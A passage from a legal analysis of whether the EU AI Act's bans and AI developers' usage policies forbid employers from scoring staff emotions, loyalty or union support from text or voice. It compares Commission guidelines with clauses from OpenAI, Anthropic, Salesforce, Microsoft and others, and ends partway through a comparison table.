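A system could score emotions from both typing rhythm and text. The Guidelines mention combining several kinds of biometric data, such as facial images and brain signals, but not biometric data with text. A sensible test is whether the biometric data contributed to the emotion score, which an engineer could check by removing the typing data and seeing whether any scores change. On that test, an employer may use typing rhythm to confirm who is logging in and score the text for mood, as long as the mood score doesn't depend on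 the rhythm. A vendor might argue that any mixed system is legal, quoting the Future of Privacy Forum's statement that the ban covers only emotions "deriving strictly from biometric data". But Article 3(39) doesn't say "solely" or "only", and the vendor's reading would make the ban very easy to avoid, because a banned anger detector for voices would become legal if it also counted swear words.

Message timestamps are probably not biometric data. They record behavior, such as answering emails at 2 a.m., but the Commission describes behavioral biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, which timestamps don't measure.

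Phone calls are a harder case. If an employer has software transcribe each call and gives only the transcript to a language model to infer the agent's mood, the resulting score is probably outside the ban on the Commission's reading, because it depends on what the agent said. One could argue that the transcript is biometric data, since it results from technical processing of a voice. But it no longer contains the agent's pitch, pace or volume, and it would read the same if someone else had spoken the same words.

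That changes if the transcript records how the agent spoke. Some transcription software adds notes such as "[sighs]" or "[laughs]". The AI Act allows software to detect a sigh, but not to use it to infer an employee's emotions. To stay outside the ban, an employer would have to remove such notes, and any measurements of pauses or speaking speed, before scoring the transcript.

Newer models can process audio directly, without a transcript. *The Model Hears You* (2025) found that, despite some safeguards, people could still use such models to detect emotions in workplace settings that the AI Act may cover. If an employer asks one of these models how an agent felt on a call, the employer can't easily show that the answer came from the words alone, because the model also had the sound of the voice. Telling the model to ignore tone of voice doesn't prove that it did. The paper recommends the principle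 of least privilege, a computer security rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Here that would mean giving the scoring model only a plain transcript.

The manager who reads the results may not be able to see the difference, because two call centers could receive the same mood scores even though only one of them might be breaking the law.

### Could writing style be biometric?

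Text could also fall under the ban even if the ban is limited to biometric data. People have habits of vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, which software can sometimes use to work out who wrote an anonymous text. Writing is behavior, so a lawyer could argue that a person's style is a "behavioral characteristic" and that data about it is biometric. This argument is easier to make because the Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require that the data identify anyone, so the style wouldn't have to be distinctive.

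The argument that writing style is biometric data probably fails. The Commission's examples of behavioral biometrics all come from the body, including gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeats and the motion of signing one's name. People can also control their words far more than their pulse, and Wendehorst and Duller's study excludes the content of communications from biometrics for roughly this reason. Every sentiment model analyzes how people write, so if writing style were biometric data, the Commission's exemption for text would cover almost nothing. A court that wanted to protect employees' messages could do so more directly by rejecting the biometric limit.

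### Mood scores from text

Test cases 1 (the department average) and 2 (the personal mood score) use only message text, and the employer has no medical or safety reason for either. On the broad reading, the answer depends on the details of the design, so the table also includes two variants.

| Practice | Commission's reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mood score for each employee (case 2) | Outside the ban | Banned |
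| Department average, calculated from scores for individual messages (case 1) | Outside the ban | Probably banned |
| One mood score for a department's pooled messages, with no individual scores | Outside the ban | Arguable |
| Tone check that a writer runs on their own draft | Outside the ban | Probably outside the ban |

Even on the broad reading, the system must infer the emotions "of a natural person". A system that gives a named employee a monthly mood score clearly does this. One that reports only a department average probably does too, if it scores individual messages first. If a model instead produces a single score from all of the department's messages together, the employer can compare this to the Commission's example of measuring the general mood of a crowd, though the comparison would be weak for a department of three people.

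An employer might also argue that its software rates messages rather than people. "This email is negative" describes a text, much as "she is smiling" describes a face. This distinction could explain why a tone check on a draft would be legal even under the broad reading, and a court could still accept the Commission's example about the article for the same reason. The argument wouldn't help an employer that collects the labels under someone's name and calls the result their mood.

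For now, an employer that scores only text can rely on the Commission's view that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't apply, although other laws do. But the Court of Justice could later adopt the broad reading. Its interpretation of a provision normally applies from the date the provision took effect, so such a ruling could make scoring done in 2025 unlawful, though authorities would be unlikely to fine an employer for following the Guidelines. Even without a ruling, an employer that scores chats and later switches on the same product's voice analysis for calls moves from case 2 to case 5, which the Commission considers banned.

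## Do the AI Act's other bans cover loyalty scores or guesses about union support?

Disloyalty and support for a union aren't emotions in the ordinary sense, even if an employee feels strongly about both. The workplace emotion ban is therefore a poor fit for test cases 3 (the loyalty score) and 4 (the union guess), whether or not it covers text. Article 5 of the AI Act now contains ten bans, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. Three of the others could matter to employers because they cover sorting people by biometric data, social scoring and predicting crimes.

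### What disloyalty and union support are

A model that reads staff messages can draw at least five kinds of conclusion about the writer. The messages below are invented.

| What the software infers | Sample message | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | "I'm furious about the new shifts." | Angry |
| Attitude | "Management never tells us the whole truth." | Distrusts management |
| Intention | "I'm handing in my notice once the bonus arrives." | Plans to quit |
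| Opinion | "Every warehouse should have a union." | Supports unions |
| Membership | "My union dues went up again." | Union member |

An emotion is something a person feels at the time, and it usually passes. An attitude is a lasting stance toward someone or something, which a person can hold without feeling much on a given day. An intention is a plan to act. An opinion is a view about what is true or right. Membership is a factual affiliation that the union's records could confirm.

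Any of these can occur without the others. A contented employee may support a union, and a furious one may have no plans to leave. Some people join a union for its legal insurance and care little about its campaigns, and some of its strongest supporters never join.

"Disloyalty" can mean an attitude, such as not caring what happens to the company, or an intention, such as planning to leak a document. Many loyalty scores are predictions rather than measures of either. Software may rate someone as likely to quit because people who wrote similar messages quit, even if this person has never considered it. Support for a union is mainly an opinion, but an employer who wants to measure it may be more interested in whether a worker intends to vote for the union or is a member.

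### Loyalty and the emotion ban

The Commission applies the emotion ban to intentions as well, which would include an employee's plan to quit. It is less clear whether the ban covers attitudes. The Commission's warning against relabeling emotions concerns an "angry attitude", which is anger under another name. Distrust of management is harder to classify, because someone can calmly distrust their managers for years, and the Guidelines don't say that every attitude counts as an emotion.

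On the Commission's reading, these distinctions matter only for software that uses biometric data. The Commission would consider software banned if it infers from the sound of an agent's voice that the agent plans to quit. The emotion ban doesn't apply to software that infers the same plan from the agent's chat messages, whether the vendor calls the result an emotion, an attitude or an intention.

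Lawyers who think the emotion ban covers text have a different problem with loyalty scores, because the definition that limits the ban to biometric data is also the one that includes "intentions". If they set that definition aside to avoid the limit, they also lose the best argument that the ban covers intentions.

On that broad reading, a loyalty score drawn from text would be banned only if the software inferred emotions to produce it. Some products do infer emotions, such as Veriato's, which looks for hostility and anxiety in messages. A model that uses a year of emails to predict directly that a worker is "72% likely to quit" might not infer any, and it would be difficult for an outsider to show whether it had.

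### Union membership and biometric data

Article 5(1)(g) is the only ban in the AI Act that names trade union membership. It forbids AI systems that sort individual people, based on their biometric data, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Unlike the emotion ban, it has no exception for medical or safety reasons. It exempts the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that training data represent different ethnic groups equally. That exemption wouldn't cover an employer trying to find out which employees belong to a union.

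The article itself contains the biometric limit, so this limit isn't open to the same dispute as the emotion ban's. The Commission adds that biometric categorization doesn't include sorting people by their social media activity, or by clothes and accessories such as scarves or crosses.

One of the Commission's examples, repeated in CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, is software that guesses social media users' political orientation from biometric data in their photos to target them with political messages. This ban would not cover software that made the same guess from users' written posts.

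The ban's limit to biometric data has odd results for employers. It bans software that claims to recognize union members by their faces, which is unlikely to work, but not software that infers membership from an email saying "My union dues went up again", which is almost certainly right. A camera system that picked out union badges would presumably also fall outside the ban, because a badge is an accessory. The Commission justifies the ban partly by saying that companies can extract sensitive information from biometric data without people's knowledge, but an employer can do that with stored emails too. EU data protection law protects information about union membership whatever its source.

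Even if the software in case 4 used voices instead of text, the employer could argue that the ban covers guesses about union membership, not support. A court might answer that the belief that workers should organize is a political opinion, which the ban also lists, or that a support score is an indirect way of finding members. The ban also applies only to systems that categorize people individually. The Commission says it doesn't apply if a system categorizes a whole group without looking at the individuals in it.

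### Social scoring at work

The ban on social scoring, Article 5(1)(c), isn't limited to biometric data, so it can apply to scores drawn from text. Nor is it limited to governments. *Recital 31*, which explains the ban, refers to scoring by "public or private actors". The AI Act bans certain combinations of scoring and bad treatment, but doesn't define a "social score".

In a hypothetical case, an employer has software read a year of a dispatcher's emails and chats. The dispatcher complained about overtime several times and once joked about joining a competitor. The software returns a loyalty score of 31 out of 100, and HR dismisses the dispatcher because of it, though nobody accuses the dispatcher of breaking a rule.

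The ban applies only if the case meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The employer uses one. The vendor is separately responsible for selling it.
2. The system must evaluate or classify people. The Commission accepts a number, a ranking or a label as a score. It compares such scores to the one in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency that predicted whether people would repay loans by grouping them with similar borrowers. The Court of Justice called this profiling, and the Commission thinks it may also count as evaluation under Article 5(1)(c). A loyalty score makes the same kind of prediction about a different behavior.
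3. The evaluation must extend over "a certain period of time". In guidelines for equality bodies from December 2025, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, says that one-time grading isn't banned unless the data span a period. A year of messages does. A score for one email probably wouldn't count.
4. The evaluation must be based on social behavior or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The Commission counts behavior in business settings as social behavior, and its long list of personal characteristics includes reliability, which is close to loyalty.
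5. The score must lead to detrimental or unfavorable treatment. Losing a job is clearly detrimental. The score doesn't have to be the only cause, so having a manager review it first wouldn't necessarily avoid the ban. The Commission considers it enough if the AI's output played "a sufficiently important role".
6. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behavior.

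The dispatcher's case seems to meet the first five easily. The employer's best defense would be that it used work messages to make a decision about work, and that the decision was justified.

### Did the data come from an unrelated context?

The answer depends partly on how narrowly a court defines "contexts". If it treats everything on the employer's systems as a single "work" context, the dismissal took place in the same context as the messages. But it could also distinguish a chat in which colleagues arrange deliveries from one in which they complain over lunch. The Commission gives some support for this distinction, because it considers whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation and says that such scoring usually goes against people's reasonable expectations.

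It is easier to argue that a loyalty score is banned social scoring if the software also uses information from outside work. Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace*, a law firm's summary of the bans, lists as examples of banned social scoring profiling employees by their social media activity to assess job performance and using unrelated personal data to decide on benefits. An employer that added the dispatcher's public Facebook posts to the loyalty score would therefore be taking a larger risk than one that used only work email.

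Private messages on a work account fall somewhere in between. If the dispatcher wrote to a spouse about money problems and the software treated this as a sign that the dispatcher might sell company secrets, the information would come from family life even though the employer owned the server. The Guidelines don't discuss this situation.

### Was the dismissal out of proportion?

The dispatcher doesn't need to prove that the contexts were unrelated, because unjustified or disproportionate treatment is enough. This is probably the stronger argument, because the dispatcher only complained and joked, and losing a job is a severe response to that. If the employer says it acted on what the dispatcher might do later, there was no misconduct to justify the dismissal.

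The Commission gives a fairly similar example of disproportionate treatment, in which a municipality scores how trustworthy its residents are, then withdraws public benefits from those with low scores and watches them more closely. The score includes minor failings such as returning library books late and not volunteering enough. Loyalty to an employer is a kind of trustworthiness, and a joke about a competitor is about as serious as a late library book. The main difference is that a municipality has public power over its residents, but the Commission says private scoring can do similar harm.

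By contrast, the Commission allows an insurer to raise a driver's premium when a device in the car records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate. The insurer is responding to what the driver did, and speeding affects the risk it insures. An employer would be in a comparable position if it gave extra security training to someone who had emailed confidential files to a private account.

An employer could raise several objections to treating the dismissal as social scoring:

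- Recital 31 describes scores based on behavior "in multiple contexts", and this score used only work messages. But the recital mentions inferred or predicted characteristics as an alternative, and the article itself doesn't require multiple contexts.
- The recital also protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and the Commission mentions "specific employee evaluations" as legitimate. Bird & Bird likewise says that employers may score job performance if this is proportionate and justified. But the Commission attaches the condition that any bad treatment must be justified, so this objection leads back to the same question.
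- The AI Act classes many systems that monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk, which means that the legislators meant to allow them. This is a good reason not to treat every staff score as social scoring. It is a weaker defense for dismissing someone over a score, since the ban targets the combination of the two.

The employer would have a better defense if the software had led it to real misconduct. Suppose the low score prompted an investigation that found the dispatcher had sold a customer list. The employer could then say that it dismissed the dispatcher for the sale and used the score only to decide whom to investigate. The investigation itself might still be unfavorable treatment, because the Commission counts singling people out for additional inspections as such, but an inspection is much easier to justify than a dismissal.

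The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that providers and deployers must be able to show the authorities that their scoring is legitimate, which includes showing what data they use and where it comes from. An employer that can't explain why the dispatcher got 31 rather than 60 would struggle to show that its scoring is legitimate.

### Predicting a leak

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offense "based solely on" profiling or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or likely behavior. Scoring someone's messages for loyalty would normally count as profiling. The ban is not limited to systems that use biometric data.

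Much of what employers call disloyalty isn't a crime, including quitting, organizing a union and, normally, criticizing the boss. Leaking is less clear, because passing on trade secrets can be a crime, while repeating an embarrassing story from a meeting may only breach an employment contract. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that national law often determines whether something is a criminal offense, although the Court of Justice can review the country's classification. The same "leak risk" score could therefore predict a crime in one member state but not in another.

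The word "solely" also limits the ban, which doesn't apply when AI supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If access logs show that an engineer copied 4,000 confidential design files to a private drive, software may help an investigator assess what happened. The Commission says any additional elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a vendor can't avoid the ban by adding the engineer's job title to the profile. A score built from 130 data points may still rest solely on profiling if none of them is evidence of a crime.

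Messages can serve as that evidence. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery, and the facts include conversations about buying weapons in dark web chat groups. An email that says "I'll send you the formula tonight, same price as before" could be a comparable fact, but a year of gloomy emails only adds to the sender's profile.

For most employers, though, the bigger obstacle is that the Commission thinks the ban rarely covers private companies. In section 5.2.4 of the Guidelines, it describes the situations in which it does:

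- The law entrusts the company with public powers to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.
- The police or another law enforcement authority asks the company to predict crimes on its behalf.
- The company has a legal duty to assess the risk that people will commit specific crimes. The Commission's example is a bank that must screen its customers for money laundering.

An ordinary employer worried about leaks is in none of these situations. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a company that assesses risks in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests, if any connection to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A bank would therefore probably be outside the ban when it scores its staff to protect its own secrets, though it could fall under the ban when it scores its customers to meet its legal duty.

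That reasoning is less convincing when an employer buys software specifically to predict theft of trade secrets, since predicting a crime is then the software's whole purpose. Article 5(1)(d) doesn't mention police or public powers, and Recital 42, which explains the ban, says people should be judged on what they actually do. An employee could argue that this principle matters just as much when the accuser is an employer. The argument isn't hopeless, but the Commission's specific examples favor the employer, who would probably win.

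### Verdicts on the loyalty score and the union guess

No authority seems to have ruled on a case like 3 or 4, so the answers here are interpretation. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reports that the Danish agency has completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries. The official examples of social scoring mostly concern public services, insurance and credit. The German Bundesnetzagentur uses the example of a welfare agency that looks for fraud.

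In case 3, calculating a loyalty score from text probably isn't banned in itself, but dismissing someone because of the score probably is, unless the employer can point to conduct that justifies the dismissal. Milder consequences are harder to judge. Rewards can also count as unfavorable treatment, because the Commission says favoring some people may mean treating others less favorably. For example, giving bonuses only to staff with high loyalty scores would treat everyone else worse.

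In case 4, too, the ban on social scoring is the only one of these bans likely to apply. The guess comes from text rather than biometric data, and supporting a union isn't a crime, so the bans on biometric categorization and crime prediction don't apply. An employer that treats likely supporters worse has even less justification than in case 3, where a low loyalty score might be connected to a legitimate concern, such as protecting customer data. Supporting a union isn't misconduct, so almost any penalty for it would be unjustified.

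| What the employer does with a score from text | Does the social scoring ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Offers employees with low loyalty scores a voluntary talk about their workload | Probably not |
| Checks the downloads of employees with low loyalty scores more often | Arguable; depends on what data the score uses and whether the checks are justified |
| Dismisses an employee because of a low loyalty score | Probably |
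| Gives likely union supporters worse shifts | Probably |
| Cuts overtime at sites where the software finds strong union support | Probably, because the ban also protects groups |
| Keeps a list of likely union supporters but hasn't acted on it | Arguable |

The unused list is the hardest of these cases. Article 5(1)(c) refers to a score "leading to" bad treatment, which suggests that something must already have happened to the people on the list. But the Commission says the ban can apply before any harm occurs, if the system is intended to cause harm or capable of causing it. It reasons that the ban also covers selling such systems, which happens before anyone uses them.

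Read literally, "capable" would cover almost any staff score, because a manager can misuse almost any score. A court would more likely look at why the employer made the list and what it planned to do with it. An employer could say it only wanted to know how many people would attend an information meeting about the union, but it wouldn't need their names for that.

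## Which AI developers forbid inferring workers' emotions, and does that include text?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid employers from using their models to infer workers' emotions, and neither company's clause mentions biometric data. Read literally, the clauses cover emotions inferred from emails as well as from voices. But both companies seem to have taken some of their wording from the AI Act, and the European Commission thinks the Act's ban doesn't cover text.

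### Six clauses compared

OpenAI's list of things customers may "never" do includes "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings". The only exception is for inferences "necessary for medical or safety reasons". The clause doesn't restrict inferring the emotions of a business's customers.

Anthropic's clause applies in any setting. Customers may not "build or support emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer the emotions "of a natural person", again except for medical or safety reasons. The word "build" matters because an employer that has Claude write a program to score emails for anger with a word list is using Claude to build the system, even if Claude never reads an email. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

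Salesforce (2025), which sells business software, forbids "detecting, inferring, or assessing individuals' emotions" at work and in educational institutions, with the same two exceptions. Its policy covers AI features in services from Salesforce and its affiliates, and in other companies' products that work with those services. Salesforce owns Slack, so the clause could apply to an AI tool that scores Slack messages, whichever company made the model.

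Three other companies limit their clauses to certain kinds of data. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct forbids inferring emotional states from "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", and gives facial expressions and speech patterns as examples. This is close to the AI Act's definition of biometric data, though the clause doesn't use that term. The *Usage Policy* (2024) of Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, bars inferring emotions "based on biometric data". Writer's *Acceptable use policy* bars inferring emotions "using biometrics" at work or in education. In other settings, Writer treats inferring emotions from biometric data as a "high risk" use, which it allows if customers obey the law, provide human oversight and quality checks, and tell people about the AI.

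| Developer | Data covered | Setting covered | Exceptions | Date of version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No limit stated | Work and education | Medical or safety reasons | Effective 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No limit stated | Any | Medical or safety reasons; some agreed, aggregated or anonymized analysis | Effective 12 November 2026 |
| Salesforce | No limit stated | Work and education | Medical or safety reasons | 5 August 2025 |
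| Microsoft | Physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics | Any | No medical or safety exception | 1 April 2025 |
| Cohere | Biometric data | Any | None in the clause | 21 November 2024 |
| Writer | Biometric data | Work and education | None in the clause | Undated |

### Developers with no emotion clause

Four developers' policies have no clause about inferring emotions: Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025), the Responsible AI Policy of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), and the acceptable use policy of xAI, which the company now publishes under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Davidson and colleagues compared five developers' terms in November 2025 and named only Anthropic and OpenAI as restricting systems that infer emotions. They also found Google's terms scattered across its many products, so the terms for a particular service could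 contain a clause that the general policy lacks.

These four companies do require customers to obey the law, and AWS mentions the AI Act by name. An employer in the EU that used one of their models to score the mood of its agents' voices would break the developer's terms by breaking the Act. On the Commission's reading, an employer that scored only text would break neither the Act nor the terms, as long as it followed the developer's other rules and other laws.

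When a company sells access to another company's model, more than one policy may apply. AWS tells customers of Bedrock, its service for using various companies' models, to check the model provider's policy before they build anything. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who uses Claude through a cloud provider, so an employer can't avoid the emotion clause by using Claude on AWS. Microsoft's code covers the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. An employer that uses one there must follow Microsoft's narrower emotion clause, and the employer's contract determines whether OpenAI's broader clause also applies. Mistral's policy doesn't cover its open models, or its products when they run on a customer's own infrastructure.

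Meta's position is less clear. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, a newsletter item from 2026, reported that Meta had deleted six prohibitions from the global terms of its Meta AI assistant, including one on "emotion recognition in the workplace or education, save as permitted by applicable law". But the next issue, Somantix Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had added six prohibitions from the AI Act to its global acceptable use policy. Meta may have just moved the clauses, although the second item names only three of the six, and emotion recognition isn't one of them. Businesses that build on Meta's models through its API agree to a different acceptable use policy, which is part of the August 2026 terms archived by ConductAtlas.

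Meta's deleted clause allowed whatever "applicable law" permitted, so an employer could have scored text wherever the law allowed it, however "emotion recognition" was defined. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies leave open whether an employer can do this.

### Where the wording came from

Anthropic added its clause in 2024, before the AI Act's ban took effect. Its May announcement, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), described the clause as prohibiting systems that infer people's emotions "for use cases like interrogation". The version that took effect on 6 June 2024 didn't mention interrogation and had no exceptions. Anthropic also forbade customers to track a person's "emotional state" without consent.

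Anthropic's current clause is closer to the AI Act. It replaces "people's emotions" with "emotions of a natural person", the phrase in Article 5(1)(f), and adds the Act's medical and safety exception. Anthropic has also dropped "emotional state" from the clause on tracking people. That clause is still relevant to employers who monitor messages because it now lists communications and online activities, among other things.

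Some of the 2024 policy already came from the AI Act, whose final text the European Parliament had approved that March. The policy banned using Claude for biometric categorization to infer traits such as trade union membership, and its list of traits matches the one in Article 5(1)(g). Anthropic limited that ban to biometric data but did not limit the emotion clause in the same way.

OpenAI's changelog records a policy update on 29 January 2025, four days before the AI Act's bans took effect, "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". It doesn't list the prohibitions. The timing suggests that OpenAI was preparing for the Act, and its current policy covers several of the same subjects as the Act's bans, including facial recognition databases and crime prediction. The emotion clause has the same wording in an October 2025 copy of the policy from OpenAI as it does today, so the latest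 revision didn't change it.

The January 2025 update also came six days before the Commission approved its draft Guidelines. If OpenAI wrote the emotion clause then, it was working from an article that doesn't mention biometric data, without the official interpretation that limited the ban to such data. OpenAI may have assumed the ban covered all data, or it may have copied the legislators' wording without thinking about text.

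### The case for including text

An employer that gives a model an employee's emails and asks how the employee feels is making an "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace", in the words of OpenAI's policy. That phrase doesn't restrict the source of the inference, and neither does "assessing individuals' emotions" in Salesforce's policy. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the European guidelines, so a US customer has no obvious reason to look there for a limit on the clause.

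Other companies' policies show that it is easy to limit the ban to biometric data. Cohere's policy did this with just the words "based on biometric data" in November 2024, before the Commission published its interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their policies since then without adding a limit.

The way people use these products also supports a broad reading. They use language models mostly to read and write text, so a clause that covered only faces, voices and other biometric data would leave out the easiest way to infer emotions with ChatGPT or Claude. This argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because newer models can also process images and audio.

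OpenAI's policy also goes beyond the AI Act in neighboring clauses. *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, an OpenAI help page for customers, describes the Act as banning facial recognition databases built by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. OpenAI's policy bans any facial recognition database made without the consent of the people in it. The help page also describes the Act's ban on real-time biometric identification in public as applying to law enforcement, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. OpenAI's policy bans the practice without that limit or those exceptions, though the company may approve exceptions for particular partners. Since OpenAI extended these two bans, it could also have meant to extend the Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions.

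### The case for stopping where the AI Act stops

The same help page also contains the best evidence for a narrow reading. OpenAI lists the practices that the AI Act prohibits and tells customers not to use its services for them, "as we explain further in Usage Policies and other terms". The sixth is "inferring emotions in the workplace or educational settings", with an exception for medical and safety uses. The emotion clause in OpenAI's own policy has nearly the same wording, so OpenAI may mean the same ban there. The Commission considers text outside that ban, and OpenAI refers readers to the Commission's guidance.

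This argument has two problems. First, the next item on the help page, about inferring traits such as union membership, does mention biometric data, so OpenAI may think, contrary to the Commission, that the Act's emotion ban has no biometric limit. Second, the page recommends the Commission's guidance to customers for assessing their "own legal obligations", not for interpreting OpenAI's policy. The page is for customers located or established in the EU, while the policy applies to customers everywhere. The page shows where the clause probably came from, but it is weaker evidence of how much the clause covers.

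Anthropic's wording gives more support to the narrow reading. Its phrase "emotional recognition systems" is almost the AI Act's defined term "emotion recognition system", which includes only systems that use biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) itself doesn't use that term. But Anthropic doesn't define its phrase, and it adds "or techniques", which suggests a wider meaning. In *Anthropic's Usage policy update*, from August 2025, the company summarized the restrictions it was keeping in its law enforcement rules as "surveillance, tracking, profiling, and biometric monitoring". Analyzing the mood of someone's emails isn't biometric monitoring, but it could be profiling or surveillance.

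Salesforce's policy also hints that its ban may be limited to biometric data. Customers who use one of the permitted exceptions must tell people when exposing them to "an emotion recognition system or a biometric categorization system". The AI Act uses the same terms in its transparency rules, and under the Act both involve biometric data. Salesforce doesn't use either term in the ban itself.

A broad reading could also forbid uses that the companies are unlikely to have meant to ban. Anthropic's clause applies in any setting, so if it covered all text, it could forbid a hotel from finding the angry complaints among its guest reviews. OpenAI's clause could forbid an employee from asking ChatGPT whether a manager's email sounds annoyed, because that means inferring an individual's emotions in the workplace.

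A narrower reading would also avoid these results without excluding all text. Anthropic placed the clause in a section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement, so one could read it as covering text only when someone uses the inferences to monitor people. The hotel could then sort its reviews, but an employer could not keep a monthly mood score for each member of staff. A similar reading of OpenAI's clause would let a worker get help with one email but forbid an employer from analyzing everyone's. Neither company explicitly distinguishes monitoring from other uses, but that distinction fits the purpose of the clauses better than a rule that depends on whether the employer analyzed a call or its transcript.

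OpenAI's clause probably covers text. Its wording is broad, the company has kept it since the Commission announced a narrower interpretation of the Act, and the main evidence against this reading is a help page about a different set of rules. The odds that Anthropic's clause covers text are closer to even, because its wording resembles the Act's biometric term and it isn't limited to particular settings, which makes a completely literal reading implausible. But scoring staff is one of the uses most likely to count as surveillance. Salesforce's clause is closer to OpenAI's, since it mentions the workplace and has the broadest verbs.

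An employer can't treat the Commission's opinion as permission from a developer, because the Guidelines interpret the AI Act and a private company may set stricter rules for its own product. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which could help the employer in a dispute. But OpenAI or Anthropic can suspend the account before a court rules, so an employer planning to rely on the narrow reading would be wise to get the developer's agreement in writing.

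### What each reading does to the exceptions

The narrow reading could also limit employers, because if the clauses mean the same as the AI Act's ban, their exceptions presumably do too. The Commission doesn't count burnout detection or general stress monitoring as "medical" reasons, or theft prevention as a "safety" reason. An employer that scored voices for signs of burnout could then rely on neither the Act's medical exception nor the developer's.

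On an ordinary reading of the policies, "medical reasons" might include a burnout program run by a company doctor. Anthropic and Salesforce require only that the inference be for a medical or safety reason, but OpenAI has a stricter requirement that it be "necessary" for that reason. A program that could get the same information by asking employees how they are would have difficulty meeting OpenAI's requirement.

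### Mood scores for departments, individuals and callers

The two readings give different answers for mood scores from text, but not from voice. The table covers only OpenAI's and Anthropic's emotion clauses and assumes the employer has no medical or safety reason for inferring emotions.

| Test case | OpenAI, if text counts | Anthropic, if text counts | Either company, if only biometric data counts |
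|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Department's average mood, from text | Probably forbidden if the software scores individual messages | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Each person's mood, from text | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the employees have agreed | Allowed |
| 5. Each person's mood, from voice | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the employees have agreed | Forbidden, with the same condition for Anthropic |

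Whether OpenAI's clause applies to the department average in case 1 depends on the words "an individual's emotions". As with the broad reading of the AI Act's ban, these words probably cover an average built from scores for individual messages, while a single score for a department's pooled messages is easier to defend. OpenAI has no exception for averages. The same reasoning applies to Salesforce, whose clause also refers to "individuals' emotions".

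Anthropic exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis", but only if nobody uses it for a purpose that the same section prohibits. Read strictly, this condition would defeat the exemption, because inferring emotions is itself a prohibited purpose. A more sensible interpretation is that an employer may calculate a department's average as long as it doesn't use the analysis to find out how particular people feel. If the system keeps individual scores and a manager can open them, the employer has moved from case 1 to case 2. An average for a team of two may have the same effect, because each member can use the average and their own mood to estimate the other's.

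The choice of reading matters most in Case 2, the personal mood score from text. As under the AI Act, arguing that the tool rates messages rather than people wouldn't help the employer, because the tool collects the ratings under each employee's name.

Among the clauses with a data limit, Cohere's and Writer's don't cover case 2, where the score is based only on the words of a message. Microsoft's probably doesn't either, although writing is a kind of behavior and "speech patterns" could conceivably include someone's choice of words. Microsoft's Purview software labels the sentiment of staff messages, which suggests the company doesn't regard sentiment analysis of text as forbidden. This evidence is indirect, because the code of conduct binds Microsoft's customers, and Purview labels messages rather than scoring people.

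All six companies' clauses apply to case 5, the mood score from voice. The software infers how agents feel from pitch and pace, which are biometric data under the AI Act and "speech patterns" under Microsoft's clause. The clauses also apply outside Europe. A call center whose agents and managers are all in Texas is normally outside the AI Act, but it would still break OpenAI's policy if it used an OpenAI model to score its agents' moods from their voices. Writer's clause is slightly less certain to apply there, because the company lists inferring emotions at work as an example of "activities that are illegal", and a customer could object that the practice is legal in Texas.

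If the Texas call center replaced the audio with plain transcripts, Cohere's and Writer's clauses would no longer apply, and Microsoft's probably wouldn't either. OpenAI's clause would no longer apply only if the narrow reading is right.

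## What do developers' policies say about profiling staff, loyalty scores and union support?

An employer can break a developer's usage policy without inferring emotions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also restrict monitoring people, profiling them and inferring their sensitive traits, and most of these clauses apply to text as well as to faces and voices. The clauses matter most for test cases 3 (the loyalty score) and 4 (the union guess), because neither loyalty nor union support is an emotion.

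| Developer | Monitoring people | Scoring or profiling people | Inferring union membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden for private or sensitive information without people's authorization | Forbidden if based on social behavior or personal traits | Forbidden if it counts as a "sensitive attribute" |
| Anthropic | Forbidden without the person's consent | Scores for trustworthiness or social behavior forbidden "without notification or their consent" | Named only in a ban on using biometric data |
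| Microsoft | Ongoing surveillance forbidden without valid consent | Forbidden if it would lead to unfair or detrimental treatment | Named only in a ban on using biometric data, but inferring "sensitive information" requires explicit consent |
| Cohere | Forbidden if illegal | Social scoring forbidden if unlawful | Inferring protected characteristics forbidden only from biometric data |

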